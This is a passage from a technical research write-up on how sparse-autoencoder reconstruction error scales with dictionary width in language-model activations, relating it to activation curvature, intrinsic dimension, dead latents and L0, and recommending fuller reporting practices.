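The shape of the activations may also explain why scaling differs between layers. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to 844 Gemma Scope dictionaries covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. At an L0 of 50, the fitted exponent about five sixths of the way through each model was within about 0.03 of the 0.181 that Gao and colleagues' formula gives for GPT-4. The exponent was lower in the middle and final layers.

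They related these exponents to the curvature of the activations and to their intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which activations vary locally. Curvature alone accounted for 93% of the variation in the exponents between layers of the 9B model. It also predicted the exponents for blocks of layers left out of the fit, while formulas based only on depth did not.

Zaher and colleagues separated the effects of curvature and dimension by building 150 synthetic surfaces on which they set the two independently. They trained TopK dictionaries with 256 to 4,096 latents on each surface. For surfaces with at least seven dimensions, intrinsic dimension mainly determined how fast the error fell with width, and curvature mainly determined the error left at the largest width. The autoencoders reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly, but a few active latents span a flat subspace, so they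 can't follow a curved surface exactly.

These controlled experiments show that curvature can produce something close to a floor. The evidence from Gemma is weaker. Most layers have only two widths in common, which is too few to separate a floor from a shallow slope, so Zaher and colleagues could estimate floors at only six layers. The amount of training also varied with width in the released dictionaries.

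The Gemma exponents use nominal width, so dead latents could contribute to the differences between layers. If *b* were 0.18 everywhere but *a* ranged from 0.7 to 1, the measured exponents would range from 0.13 to 0.18. Dead fractions vary greatly between layers in some TopK dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B. But Rajamanoharan and colleagues found few dead latents in JumpReLU dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B at a width of 131,072, which suggests the distortion is small in that model. Measuring the alive fraction in all 844 dictionaries would show whether it varies with curvature across layers.

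### What a fair comparison of widths should report

A plot of error against width should include the number of alive latents at every point, counted over a window that grows in proportion to width at fixed L0. Researchers should also publish the latent densities, so that others can apply a different cut-off and add up the slots that dense latents occupy. They should include runs with many dead latents in their results. The weather-model study's plot of how much data revival takes omits runs that never reached 90% alive latents, so it can't show how much data the hardest cases need.

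The measured L0 matters as much as the alive count. On Pythia, the JumpReLU dictionaries labelled 160 have errors of 1.34, 1.26 and 1.35 as they widen, while their L0 falls from 155 to 125. Interpolating between the widest of them and the next less sparse dictionary of that width gives an error of about 1.14 at an L0 of 155, so the final rise in error isn't evidence that extra width does harm.

In the ReLU dictionaries labelled 40, L0 instead rises from 44 to 59. Adjusting the widest dictionary's error to an L0 of 44 lowers their width exponent from an apparent 0.114 to about 0.08, while correcting for dead latents changes the exponent by only 0.005.

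Papers should report training length for each width and either show that the error had stopped falling or state that it had not. A claim about an irreducible error floor needs more than three widths, because a curve with three free parameters fits three points perfectly. Fitting the curve once against nominal width and once against the number of alive latents would show how much of the floor depends on dead latents.

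The most direct test is to train a second dictionary whose width equals the first one's alive count, at the same L0 and on the same number of tokens. For the widest JumpReLU dictionary on Pythia, the second dictionary would have about 14,400 latents and would need a training method that keeps nearly all of them alive. If it matches the wider dictionary's error, the extra latents did not improve reconstruction, even indirectly by giving training more starting directions to choose from. A third dictionary, with the original width and nearly all its latents alive, would show how much error the dead latents could have removed.
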